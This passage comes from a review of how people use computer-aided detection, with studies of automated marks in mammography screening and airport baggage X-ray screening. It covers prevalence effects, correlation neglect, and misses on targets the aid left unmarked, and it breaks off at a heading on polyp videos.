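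The aid raised d-prime by 0.54 on average, from about 2. Bartlett and McCarley compared this result with seven rules that a person and an aid could follow.

| Rule | Predicted d-prime minus actual |
|---|---|
| Weight both sets of evidence by their accuracy (the best possible) | 1.00 |
| Weight both sets of evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Shift the threshold by the ideal amount after each answer | 0.69 |
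| Say yes if either says yes (independent detection) | 0.46 |
| Let the more accurate of the two decide | 0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93 percent of the time | 0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The participants fell one unit of d-prime below the best combination. Most would have been more accurate if they had repeated the aid's answer every time. They also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong its evidence was, since they did no better with those numbers than without them. Offering points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

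The strategy people actually use with the aid is less certain. The results fit a model in which people shift their threshold in the right direction after the aid answers, but only about half as far as they should. Another model fits almost as well. In it, each person follows the aid at a fixed rate when the two disagree, and that rate varies widely from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first model because it implies a consistent pattern across people.

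On either account, these participants relied on the aid too little. Observers in the hidden-letter experiment, who lost 25 points on unmarked targets, seem to have relied on it too much. In the dot task, the dots were in plain view, so nobody could miss them by looking elsewhere, and the aid classified the whole image instead of pointing to a place in it. The task therefore measures only how people weigh an aid's classification against their own. A radiologist might search unmarked areas too little and also give too little weight to the marks that appear, and both errors would lower sensitivity.

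Bartlett and McCarley later varied the aid's accuracy in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. Aids that were right 85 or 96 percent of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60 percent of the time did not.

People fell even further short of the ideal in a task that required more searching. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-rays of luggage, with and without a 93-percent-reliable aid that gave its verdict in words. Their performance with the aid came closest to the coin-toss rule, the least efficient of those tested. This held when the researchers varied whether the verdict came before or after the image, how certain people were of what the target looked like, and how often a knife was present. Because the aid did not show where the knife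 was, it could not draw people's eyes to one part of the bag and away from the rest.

### When the reader counts the same evidence twice

Work from 2026 returns to shared difficulty and adds another way it can reduce team performance. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's as the limit on what a team can achieve. Above a certain correlation, even a perfectly rational team cannot combine the two sets of answers to beat its better member. Two other papers examine correlation neglect, in which people do not realise that their own evidence overlaps with the AI's.

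In the earlier example of a faint spot with a 20 percent chance of being a lesion, the absence of a mark lowered that chance to about 5 percent. That figure assumed that the software marks 80 percent of lesions, faint or not. If it marks only 40 percent of lesions this faint, the correct figure is about 14 percent. A reader who settles on 5 percent overlooks that the spot's faintness, already reflected in the 20 percent estimate, is also a likely reason for the missing mark. This reader would be too quick to dismiss the lesions that the software tends to miss.

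*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, showing people an informative AI signal makes their decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows how the AI's capability and the overlap between its evidence and the human's determine whether the team, the unaided human or the AI alone is most accurate. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it, but when people neglect the overlap, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. These results come from mathematical models and do not establish how often radiologists neglect the overlap.

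Better software could also reduce a team's sensitivity if readers responded to it by searching less. Suppose the AI in the hidden-letter experiment had marked 85 percent of targets instead of 75, and observers had still found 97 percent of the marked ones. If detection of unmarked targets had fallen from 56 to 29 percent, total detection would have stayed at 86.75 percent, and any larger fall would have reduced it. Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as software became more dependable. But they also thought this might not happen in screening, because cancers are so rare, and the software misses so few of them, that readers may not see enough of its failures to notice that it has improved.

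## Rare targets and even rarer unmarked targets

In most of the letter searches described so far, a third or half of the images contained a target. Cancers are much rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, and Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate of 8.6 per 1,000 for the UK in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. AI marks may worsen this effect because they leave a large group of unmarked images in which cancer is even rarer than in the full set.

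### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect in 2005 by having people search for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed two mechanisms. First, when targets are rare, a quick "no" is nearly always correct, so people learn to stop before they have looked everywhere. Second, people demand more evidence before reporting a target. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as detections, as a stricter threshold would. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe's group, rarity made people stricter but did not change d-prime, a measure of how well they distinguish targets from non-targets.

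Eye-tracking provides evidence of both mechanisms. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Rich and colleagues in which most misses of rare targets happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target. In 2016 Peltier and Becker found that rarity made people quit earlier and fail more often to identify targets. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most of the errors in that experiment came from incomplete search.

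How much each of the two mechanisms contributes depends on the task. Someone looking for a T among Ls has to inspect the letters one by one, so they can miss the T if they stop early. But people also miss rare targets that stand out at a glance, such as a horizontal line among vertical ones, and incomplete search probably doesn't explain those misses.

Some misses are slips of the hand by people who have pressed "no" hundreds of times in a row. Kunar and colleagues measured these by letting 24 people without medical training correct their last answer. The participants searched real mammograms for a pasted-in cancer, and also searched for a T among Ls.

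| Targets missed | Target in 50% of images | Target in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, first answer | 1.8% | 18.5% |
| Cancer, after corrections | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Letter T, first answer | 19.3% | 39.8% |
| Letter T, after corrections | 15.4% | 32.1% |

Slips accounted for almost half of the initial misses for rare cancers, but only a fifth for rare letters. In both tasks, the remaining misses still rose steeply as targets became rarer.

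The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only one improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It inserted short bursts of images with frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly.

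### Whether rarity affects radiologists

The evidence from medical readers is mixed. In 2003 Gur and colleagues varied how often abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures appeared, and found little effect on readers' ROC area. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss lesions more often when the lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

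But other experiments found a prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancers into the normal work of a breast screening service over six months. The readers missed about 30 percent of these cancers, a larger share than when cancers were common. Evans and colleagues found the same effect in cytologists examining cervical screening tests.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If readers only become stricter about what they report, they miss more lesions but the ROC area stays the same. Gur and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a large loss of ability, but not against a rise in misses. We would expect such a loss if radiologists left much more of each image unsearched. Rarity can still affect how radiologists search. Reed and colleagues found that readers of chest X-rays made more fixations and looked for longer at higher prevalence.

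### How AI marks change prevalence

Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and that the AI marks 90 percent of the cancers and 10 percent of the normal screens.

| | All screens | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Normal | 9,940 | 994 | 8,946 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,048 | 8,952 |
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 5.2% | 0.07% |

Cancers are rare in screening, but the AI's marks divide the screens into two groups with very different prevalence. About one in 19 marked screens contains a cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 unmarked screens. If readers respond to each group's prevalence, they should search marked screens more carefully than they would without AI, and unmarked screens less carefully.

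The size of the change depends on the software's threshold. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the AI detected 63.6 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 97.5 percent of normal screens, about the same as the first human reader. Those rates would leave about 22 cancers among 9,713 unmarked screens for the 10,000 women above, a prevalence of 0.22 percent. Software that marks fewer screens leaves more cancers unmarked, but it also gives readers more reason to search the unmarked screens.

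In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for particular kinds of item, though. Illegal items as a whole were more common, so the players were not in quite the same position as a radiologist who expects to find nothing.

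Rarity may also affect the software. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who label images for training AI also miss rare abnormalities, and that these errors can carry over into the trained system. The AI could then leave unmarked the same lesions that people tend to overlook.

### How much less search would be reasonable

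A reader with limited time should spend less of it on screens that are less likely to contain a cancer. To see how much less, suppose that each second of search has the same chance of revealing a cancer that the reader has not yet found. After t seconds, the chance that the next second reveals one is:

**chance per second = p × k × e^(−kt)**

Here p is the prevalence and k is the rate at which search finds cancers. Suppose a reader finds half of the remaining cancers every 10 seconds (k = 0.069) and spends 60 seconds on each screening exam without AI. After that minute, another second of search has about a 1 in 154,000 chance of finding a cancer. By stopping there, the reader in effect treats finding one more cancer as worth about 43 hours of reading.

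With the AI on, prevalence among unmarked screens is about nine times lower, and the chance falls to the same level after 28 seconds. This reader could therefore reasonably cut the search roughly in half. They would then miss 14 percent of the unmarked cancers instead of 1.6 percent, or 0.8 instead of 0.1 of the six in the example. They could use the time saved for marked screens or other patients.

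Stopping after 10 seconds would be too early for a reader who was willing to spend 43 hours finding one more cancer without AI. Another second would have a 1 in 43,000 chance of revealing a cancer, so finding one more would take about 12 hours of extra reading.

The reasonable search time is longer if unmarked cancers are harder to find. If the reader needed 20 seconds instead of 10 to find half of the remaining cancers, the stopping point would move from 28 to 37 seconds. These timings are invented, but they show that a ninefold fall in prevalence doesn't justify a ninefold cut in search time.

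The threshold for recalling a woman can be calculated in a similar way. With 60 cancers in 10,000 screens, the odds against cancer are about 166 to 1 overall and 1,491 to 1 on unmarked screens. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the reader should recall an average woman when the findings on her screen are at least 1.7 times as likely with cancer as without it. If her screen is unmarked, they should be at least 15 times as likely.

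Readers have little chance to learn these limits because they rarely encounter an unmarked cancer. Kunar and colleagues note that a screening centre discovers a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or at her next screening, up to three years later. People may also give too little weight to the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

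### Missing marks when cancers are rare

Half of the images had a target in the 2012 letter experiment that found the 25-point loss. In the 2020 experiments described earlier, Drew and colleagues tested ordinary and click-to-reveal marks in blocks where 50 or 10 percent of the images had a target. Ordinary marks caused a larger loss on unmarked targets at 10 percent, while click-to-reveal marks caused none.

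Kunar and colleagues studied the same question with mammograms. A new group of 24 untrained people searched for the pasted-in cancer, this time with red boxes as the AI marks. In both conditions, the simulated AI boxed the cancer in 60 percent of the images that had one, boxed only the wrong place in 20 percent, and boxed nothing in the other 20 percent. It also boxed part of 24 percent of the normal images. Participants knew that if there was a cancer, a box would probably surround it.

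| Cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided (the earlier group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| AI on, correctly marked | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| AI on, mark only elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| AI on, no marks | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, the aided group missed more of the cancers on unmarked images than the unaided group did, by 15.6 percentage points. The increase was smaller when there was a mark elsewhere on the image, as in Alberdi and colleagues' study of film readers. Both patterns suggest that people relied on the absence of marks.

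The simulated AI gave no overall benefit at 2 percent prevalence. The miss rate, weighted by how often each kind of image appeared, was 11.5 percent with the AI and 10.2 percent without it. The AI reduced misses on marked cancers, but not by enough to offset the additional misses on unmarked ones.

Part of this loss may be a prevalence effect. Overall prevalence was 2 percent, but only 0.5 percent of the images without marks contained a cancer. Unaided people might also have missed more than 10.2 percent of cancers at 0.5 percent prevalence. The experiment did not test this, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from any further reliance on the AI.

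People seem to have given up sooner on images without marks. They took 0.67 seconds on average to clear a normal one, compared with 0.93 seconds for the unaided group. Their false alarm rate on these images was 2.0 percent, up from 0.2 percent, so they hadn't become stricter about reporting cancers. But the group with AI saw 5,000 images at low prevalence while the unaided group saw 1,000, so practice or boredom could also have made the AI group faster and less accurate.

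This experiment also doesn't make clear how much rarity magnifies the effect of a missing mark. When half of the images had a cancer, people found nearly all of the cancers, which left little room for an effect to show. Measured in odds, the effect differs much less between common and rare cancers. Missing marks multiplied the odds of a miss by about 2.5 when cancers were common and 3.1 when they were rare.

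### Searching for several kinds of mass

Searching for the same cancer every time made the task unrealistically easy, so Kunar and colleagues ran further experiments in which people searched for any of four cancers and four benign masses. Twenty-four people searched unaided and another 24 had AI marks. In the low-prevalence condition, 2 percent of images contained a cancer and another 2 percent a benign mass.

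| | Unaided | AI on, no marks | AI on, mark only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, masses common | 8.5% | 13.5% | 24.8% |
| Cancers missed, masses rare | 20.0% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
| False alarms on normal images, masses rare | 13.1% | 32.2% | 47.0% |

(For normal images, the last column covers those with a false mark.)

When masses were rare, people with AI missed slightly fewer of the cancers on images without marks than people without AI did. This does not fit the researchers' general conclusion that people miss more cancers when a mark is absent than when they have no AI.

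However, the group with AI was much more willing to report a mass. The average rates for rare masses correspond to a d-prime of about 1.96 unaided and, with AI, 1.44 on images without marks and 0.77 on images marked only in the wrong place. People with AI were therefore worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, but the miss rates did not show this because they also said yes more readily. The two groups were different people, so some of the difference may not be due to the AI.

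Participants probably overlooked more cancers than the figures for misplaced marks show, because they did not have to say where the mass was. On normal images, a false mark led them to report a mass almost half of the time.

Participants who reported a mass then classified it as cancerous or benign. They correctly identified 74 percent of the detected cancers on images without marks, but only 60 percent of those outside a mark. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed the AI would have marked a real cancer. In a clinic, a reader who reasoned this way could notice a cancer and still not recall the woman.

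People missed unexpectedly many masses when masses were common, and the researchers suspected that habits had carried over from the long low-prevalence sessions. They tested 24 more people only in sessions where masses were common. These people still missed 14.6 percent of cancers on images without marks and 17.7 percent on images where the only marks were elsewhere, so carry-over was not the main cause.

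### When and how the AI gives its opinion

Kunar next tested whether delaying the marks would help, in two experiments published in 2022, each with 20 untrained participants. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites them in support of second-reader use. Ten percent of the mammograms contained a cancer. Of these, the AI again marked the cancer correctly on 60 percent, marked only the wrong place on 20 percent and left 20 percent without marks. It put false marks on a quarter of the normal images.

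| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: marks shown with the image | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment: marks available on request after an initial answer | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment: marks shown with the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment: marks always shown after an initial answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Optional marks helped little because people asked to see them on only 34 percent of images. When the marks always appeared after an initial answer, people missed fewer cancers overall, but they missed more of the correctly marked ones (11 percent, up from 6 percent). They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

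The improvement came from cancer images marked only in the wrong place, more likely because participants searched before any mark could distract them than because false marks prompted them to answer "yes". Participants gave no location, so some may have changed their answer because of a false mark, but on normal images they accepted false marks about equally often with and without the delay. On cancers without any marks, the delay made no significant difference. The experiments had no unaided condition, so they could not show whether either arrangement was safer for these cancers than no AI.

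Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the mammogram. Their four experiments had 39, 39, 38 and 36 participants, none of them medical experts. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The AI correctly classified two thirds of the cancers and two thirds of the normal images. Its warning read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". On images without a warning, two of the groups saw no message, while the other two saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

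Overall, people missed more cancers when the AI gave no warning. A message beside the image cannot draw the eyes to one part of the breast, so people can miss more cancers even without a mark that attracts their attention. The difference between images with and without a warning was larger when every image had a message. If the AI warns about every cancer it detects, "Cancer Absent" gives people no more information than the lack of a message, but they seem to have found it more persuasive.

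The warnings mainly changed how willing people were to report a cancer (P < 0.001). Their effect on d-prime was not significant overall (P = 0.10), which suggests that demanding more evidence mattered more here than searching less. People missed the fewest cancers when the AI displayed "Cancer Present" and otherwise displayed nothing.

These results call for caution because none of the groups searched unaided, so the experiments compared flagged cancers with unflagged ones instead of measuring the loss caused by the AI. The group that saw only "Cancer Likely" warnings also missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which the researchers could not explain. Finally, the AI was too inaccurate to make unflagged cancers very rare. When it flagged nothing, the prevalence fell only from 10 to about 5 percent, a much smaller drop than in the screening example.

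Strong warnings about the AI's errors can reduce reliance on it, but in Kunar and Watson's 2023 test at 10 percent prevalence, such warnings reduced false alarms but not misses.

### Evidence from trained readers

The participants in these experiments were students and other untrained people, many of whom spent only a second or so on each mammogram. Radiologists have far more experience and more reason to be careful, but testing them at realistic prevalence is difficult. If there are six cancers in every 1,000 screens and the AI marks 90 percent of those cancers, a researcher would need about 167,000 screens to obtain 100 unmarked cancers.

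Researchers usually compensate for this rarity by adding cancer cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, compared workflows in which either the AI or a human read first. It warns that the added cases may have made readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they corrected errors should not be taken as an estimate for routine screening. Because every workflow had the same enrichment, the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute rates.

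Professional radiologists may also weigh an AI's opinion differently from students. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen. The first error would make a radiologist less likely to dismiss a suspicious spot just because the AI had not marked it, while the second, the correlation neglect described earlier, would make them more likely to dismiss a faint unmarked one.

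## Automated threat marking in baggage screening

Airport security screeners also search X-ray images for rare targets, often with software that marks suspicious spots. Each image shows one bag with overlapping contents. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports give screeners at most 15 seconds to decide whether a bag contains a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. If the screener rejects the bag, a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Real threats are extremely rare, but airports insert images of test threats and run covert tests, which together raise the share of bags with a threat to about 2 to 4 percent.

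Baggage screening offers evidence that is hard to get in medicine. Researchers have tested about 100 professional screeners at a time. They know which items the software is designed to detect, so they can study how well screeners find threats it was not designed to mark.

### What the software marks and where airports use it

Older software identifies explosives by their material and draws a frame around any area that might contain them. Its current version for X-ray machines that show a bag from several angles detects 75 to 90 percent of explosives and raises false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of bags. Newer software also recognises guns, knives and other items by their shape.

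The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, covers ten suppliers of this newer software. Those that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80 percent for almost every kind of item, with false alarms averaging below 5 percent. The suppliers used different test items, so these figures are only a rough guide. Most systems draw a coloured box on the image but by default don't show the kind of item detected or the software's confidence level.

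By 2026 the newer software was moving from trials into regular use. The European Civil Aviation Conference's approved list of July 2026 (ECAC, 2026) includes products from SeeTrue and Smiths Detection for CT scanners. Bielby (2026) reports in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* that the airport's operator began introducing such software in January. CATSA, Canada's screening authority, describes live data collection at Toronto Pearson in *Beyond the Checkpoint*, and *Research and Application of Advanced Technical Means* (2025) describes a pilot in China.

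### Early experiments with simulated luggage

In 2005 Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale X-rays of luggage. They compared direct cues, which pointed to a possible knife, with indirect cues, which only warned that the bag might contain one, and then made the aid fail. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that direct cues helped the students, especially when the aid was reliable, but that students missed most of the knives when the cue pointed to the wrong place. The miss rate alone does not show how many of those misses the cue caused.

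McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, examined whether age affects how people use an aid. They had 45 young and 45 older adults screen simulated luggage, some of them with an aid that detected 90 percent of threats and raised false alarms on 25 percent of harmless bags. In a later experiment that also recorded gaze, Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues (2006), in *Age and automation interact to influence performance*, found that the effect of automation depended on age.

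People had more reason to trust the 2003 aid when it was silent than when it raised an alarm. An alarm multiplied the odds of a threat by 3.6 (0.90/0.25), while silence divided them by 7.5 (0.75/0.10). An aid with many false alarms can therefore still encourage people to rely on it when it is silent.

### Bombs that the software left unmarked

Most later experiments tested working screeners with software that detects explosives. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at detecting complete bombs, so the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. Screeners with less than a year's experience got better at detecting both. But screeners could still have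 become worse at detecting the bombs that the software missed, even though their detection improved overall.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger examined the bombs that the software missed separately from those it marked. They built bombs, guns and knives into laptops and other electronic devices and analysed data from 98 professional screeners. One group saw the devices in trays without software, another in trays with software, and a third inside packed bags with software. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The simulated software marked 12 of the bombs and 34 of the harmless images.

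| Share of images that screeners rejected | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bombs, marked | 58% | 46% |
| 4 bombs, not marked | 40% | 18% |
| 34 harmless images, false mark | 13% | 8% |
| 302 harmless images, no mark | 9% | 3% |

Screeners missed 60 percent of the bombs that the software left unmarked in trays and 82 percent of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the software, but the results don't establish this. The four unmarked bombs may have been hard to see, and the study doesn't report how often unaided screeners detected them. The rates for the group that saw the trays with software imply that it detected about 54 percent of all 16 bombs, and the unaided group detected significantly fewer. The aided group's 40 percent detection rate for the four unmarked bombs in trays could therefore reflect little or no loss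 from using the software.

False alarms also count against the explanation that screeners had become too reluctant to reject unmarked trays. The software nearly doubled the overall false alarm rate, which implies that the unaided group rejected about 5 percent of harmless images. The group with software rejected a higher share, 9 percent, even of the harmless images that had no mark.

No group screened bags unaided. Screeners missed more unmarked bombs in bags than in trays, mainly because they rejected fewer images of any kind. For images with no mark, the average rates give a d-prime of about 1.09 for trays and 0.97 for bags.

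Screeners in the 2025 experiment, where the bombs were not hidden in electronic devices, detected most of the bombs that the software left unmarked. The software marked 48 of the 64 bombs, and the three groups of screeners detected between 90 and 93 percent of all 64. To reach those totals, each group must have found at least 60 percent of the 16 unmarked bombs, even if it found every marked one.

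Screeners in the 2022 experiment also dismissed about half of the correct marks. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) cites several studies in which people complied more with alarms when a larger share of them were correct. In 2022, 26 percent of the software's alarms were correct (12 of 46), compared with 60 percent in 2025 (48 of 80). Bombs inside laptops are also hard to recognise, which probably contributed to the dismissals.

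### Guns and knives when the software looks only for explosives

Screeners who know that the software looks only for explosives should not take the absence of a mark to mean that a tray has no guns or knives. The 2022 experiment is consistent with this, since the groups with and without software saw the same unmarked guns and knives in trays, and the software had no significant effect on detection.

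A mark elsewhere in the bag might still distract the screener. The 2025 experiment tested this with 99 screeners, who were told how often the software gave false alarms. Each judged 534 colour images of bags, including 32 with a gun and 32 with a knife. The three groups saw the same number of false marks, but in different places.

| Group | False marks on harmless bags | Guns with a false mark elsewhere | Knives with a false mark elsewhere |
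|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags only | 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Gun and knife bags only | 0 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 of 32 | 8 of 32 |

Screeners detected significantly fewer knives in the two groups where some knife bags had a false mark than in the group where only harmless bags had one. Knife detection differed by about 8 percentage points across the groups. For guns, which are easier to detect, only the mixed group did significantly worse than the group with false marks on harmless bags alone.

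The usual explanations for missed unmarked lesions do not fit this loss well. Screeners recognised most of the false marks as false, so they usually had no first finding that could make them stop looking. The marks were for explosives, so the absence of one on a knife could not have reassured them. The remaining explanation is that the mark drew their attention, as the circle did on briefly flashed chest X-rays. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so any time screeners spent checking a false mark may have reduced the time they spent searching the rest of the bag, as the fixed-time account of the letter experiments predicts.

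The size of the loss is harder to interpret. If knives became harder to find only when there was a false mark elsewhere in the bag, an average drop of 8 points would mean a drop of about 16 points on those knives when half of all knives had such a mark. In the mixed group, where only a quarter did, it would mean a drop of about 32 points. Screeners in the mixed group may also have missed more knives in bags without marks, or the groups may have differed from the start. The study had no unaided group to help separate these possibilities.

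The scoring may also have exaggerated the danger. Screeners had to click on the item they thought was prohibited, so someone who clicked on the false mark was counted as missing the knife. At a checkpoint, the same mistake would send the bag for a further search that might reveal the knife. However, Huegli and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in real work, because threats are much rarer there than in their experiment, where 24 percent of bags contained one.

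Software that also marks guns and knives will give screeners a reason to trust that unmarked bags don't contain them. If it detects 90 percent of knives and raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless bags, the odds that a bag contains a knife fall by a factor of 9.5 when the software leaves it unmarked. The null result from 2022 therefore can't show that screeners using the newer software will find the knives it misses as often as they would without it. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of whether airport screeners focus less with this software and whether its misses cause harm. CASRA was still analysing the data in June 2025.

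Screeners also need to know what their system covers. According to CASRA, essentially all the newer products detect guns and knives, but only some detect hand grenades, power banks or large electronic devices. A screener who wrongly assumes that the software marks grenades could take the absence of a mark as evidence that a bag contains none.

Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) found in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* that training can raise trust among screeners who like engaging with technology but lower it among those who do not. In the 2022 experiment, however, screeners' stated trust in the software was not significantly correlated with either compliance or reliance.

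### Searching every marked bag

An airport can let the screener judge each automated mark, or it can send every marked bag for a further search (automatic rejection). Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues compared both arrangements with unaided screening. Automatic rejection gave the best detection but also produced slightly more false alarms.

The table uses rates from the 2022 experiment to show how much this could matter. It assumes that the further search finds every bomb and that screeners would reject unmarked images as often as they did in the experiment.

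| | Bombs stopped | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener judges marks | 54% | 9% |
| Trays, every marked one searched | 85% | 18% |
| Bags, screener judges marks | 39% | 4% |
| Bags, every marked one searched | 80% | 13% |

All of this gain comes from correct marks that screeners would otherwise have dismissed. Automatic rejection does not help detect unmarked bombs, and both Huegli papers recommend that screeners still inspect every image. Automatic rejection could help detect a knife in a bag that has a false mark, but only if the next screener opens the bag, because a test for traces of explosive would not reveal the knife.

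Some checkpoints may stop showing unmarked bags to screeners. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the April approval covers such "alarm-only" screening. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a company representative says that bags without an alarm pass through without manual inspection. Hold baggage is already screened this way, according to *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019).

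In alarm-only screening, screeners look only at bags the software marks. This prevents them from skimming unmarked bags, but it also prevents them from catching threats the software misses. If the software marks 90 percent of threats and screeners would have found 40 percent of the rest, alarm-only screening misses 4 of every 100 threats that screeners would have found in unmarked bags. It could still catch more threats overall if screeners used the time saved to find enough additional threats in marked bags.

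Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 students about a similar arrangement after they had searched simulated subway baggage. Those whose aid was right 70 percent of the time wanted to check every image it had called safe. Those whose aid was right 90 percent of the time were more willing to let it hide such images, although about 3 of every 30 threats would then be hidden. The study had only six students per group and gave no separate detection rate for threats the aid missed, so it shows what the students preferred but not how safe the arrangement was.

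Zhou also compared yes-or-no messages with graded ones that showed the aid's confidence. At 90 percent reliability, students did worse with the graded messages, and their d-prime of 1.87 was below the aid's 2.56. Graded marks had helped in the earlier dot experiments. Zhou's groups were small, so the result is weak evidence against graded displays.

### Measuring misses with inserted test threats

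Airports can use threat image projection to measure how often screeners miss unmarked threats during ordinary work. The system inserts a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener rejects the bag and then reveals the test, so screeners get feedback more promptly than radiologists usually do.

Suppose an airport inserts a test threat into 2 percent of bags and the software marks 90 percent of these threats. One bag in 500 then contains an unmarked test threat, so the airport would need 50,000 bags to collect 100 unmarked threats. In the earlier breast screening example, collecting 100 unmarked cancers took about 167,000 mammograms.

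To find out how many of these misses the software caused, the airport would also need to show the same test threats to screeners without the software, for example by turning off its marks on randomly chosen bags. If the system inserts the test threat after the software has analysed the bag, the software can never mark it. Screeners would then get regular practice at finding unmarked threats, but might also learn that a marked threat is never a test.

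The detection rates may be inaccurate. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, warns that researchers have not confirmed the reliability and validity of data from inserted threats. *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* reports a significant error in determining whether a screener correctly identified the prohibited item. As in mammography, a screener who rejects a bag because of a harmless object could be credited with detecting a knife they never saw. The researchers tested whether eye-tracking could remove this error.

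### What carries over to medicine

The US Transportation Security Administration wanted to apply knowledge from medical CT to the detection of explosives, according to the National Academies. Evidence from baggage screening can also inform medicine, particularly about false marks. If trained screeners miss knives because of marks that they mostly recognise as false, a false mark for a lung nodule might distract a radiologist from a subtle rib fracture. Berbaum and colleagues found no clear sign of such harm in their 2007 chest X-ray experiment, but their simulated AI made no false marks.

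The scope of medical software is often less clear to its users than that of baggage-screening software. A screener can tell a knife from an explosive and knows that software for detecting explosives does not mark knives. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow may not know whether it is a nodule that the software should have marked or something it is not designed to detect. The lack of a mark could therefore influence radiologists even when the software does not cover the abnormality.

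Automatic rejection is also harder to copy in cancer screening. Opening a suitcase takes a little time and usually shows whether it contains a threat. In the earlier screening example, only about one in 19 women with a mark had cancer, so recalling all of them would put many healthy women through further imaging and worry, and some through a biopsy.

Hospitals could also use inserted tests, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did in breast screening. They would have to ensure that a test image never led to treatment or delayed a real patient's result. The test cancers would need to resemble those the hospital's software misses, because removing the marks from easy cancers would teach hospitals little about how well readers find the cancers they must detect without help.

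## Eye-tracking of radiologists reading with AI marks

A few studies have tracked the eyes of trained readers as they used AI marks on real medical images. Earlier work included the letter experiments, which recorded where people looked but used participants with no medical training, and the mammography studies of 1998 to 2015, which tested radiologists without recording their gaze.

### Polyps in videos of the colon

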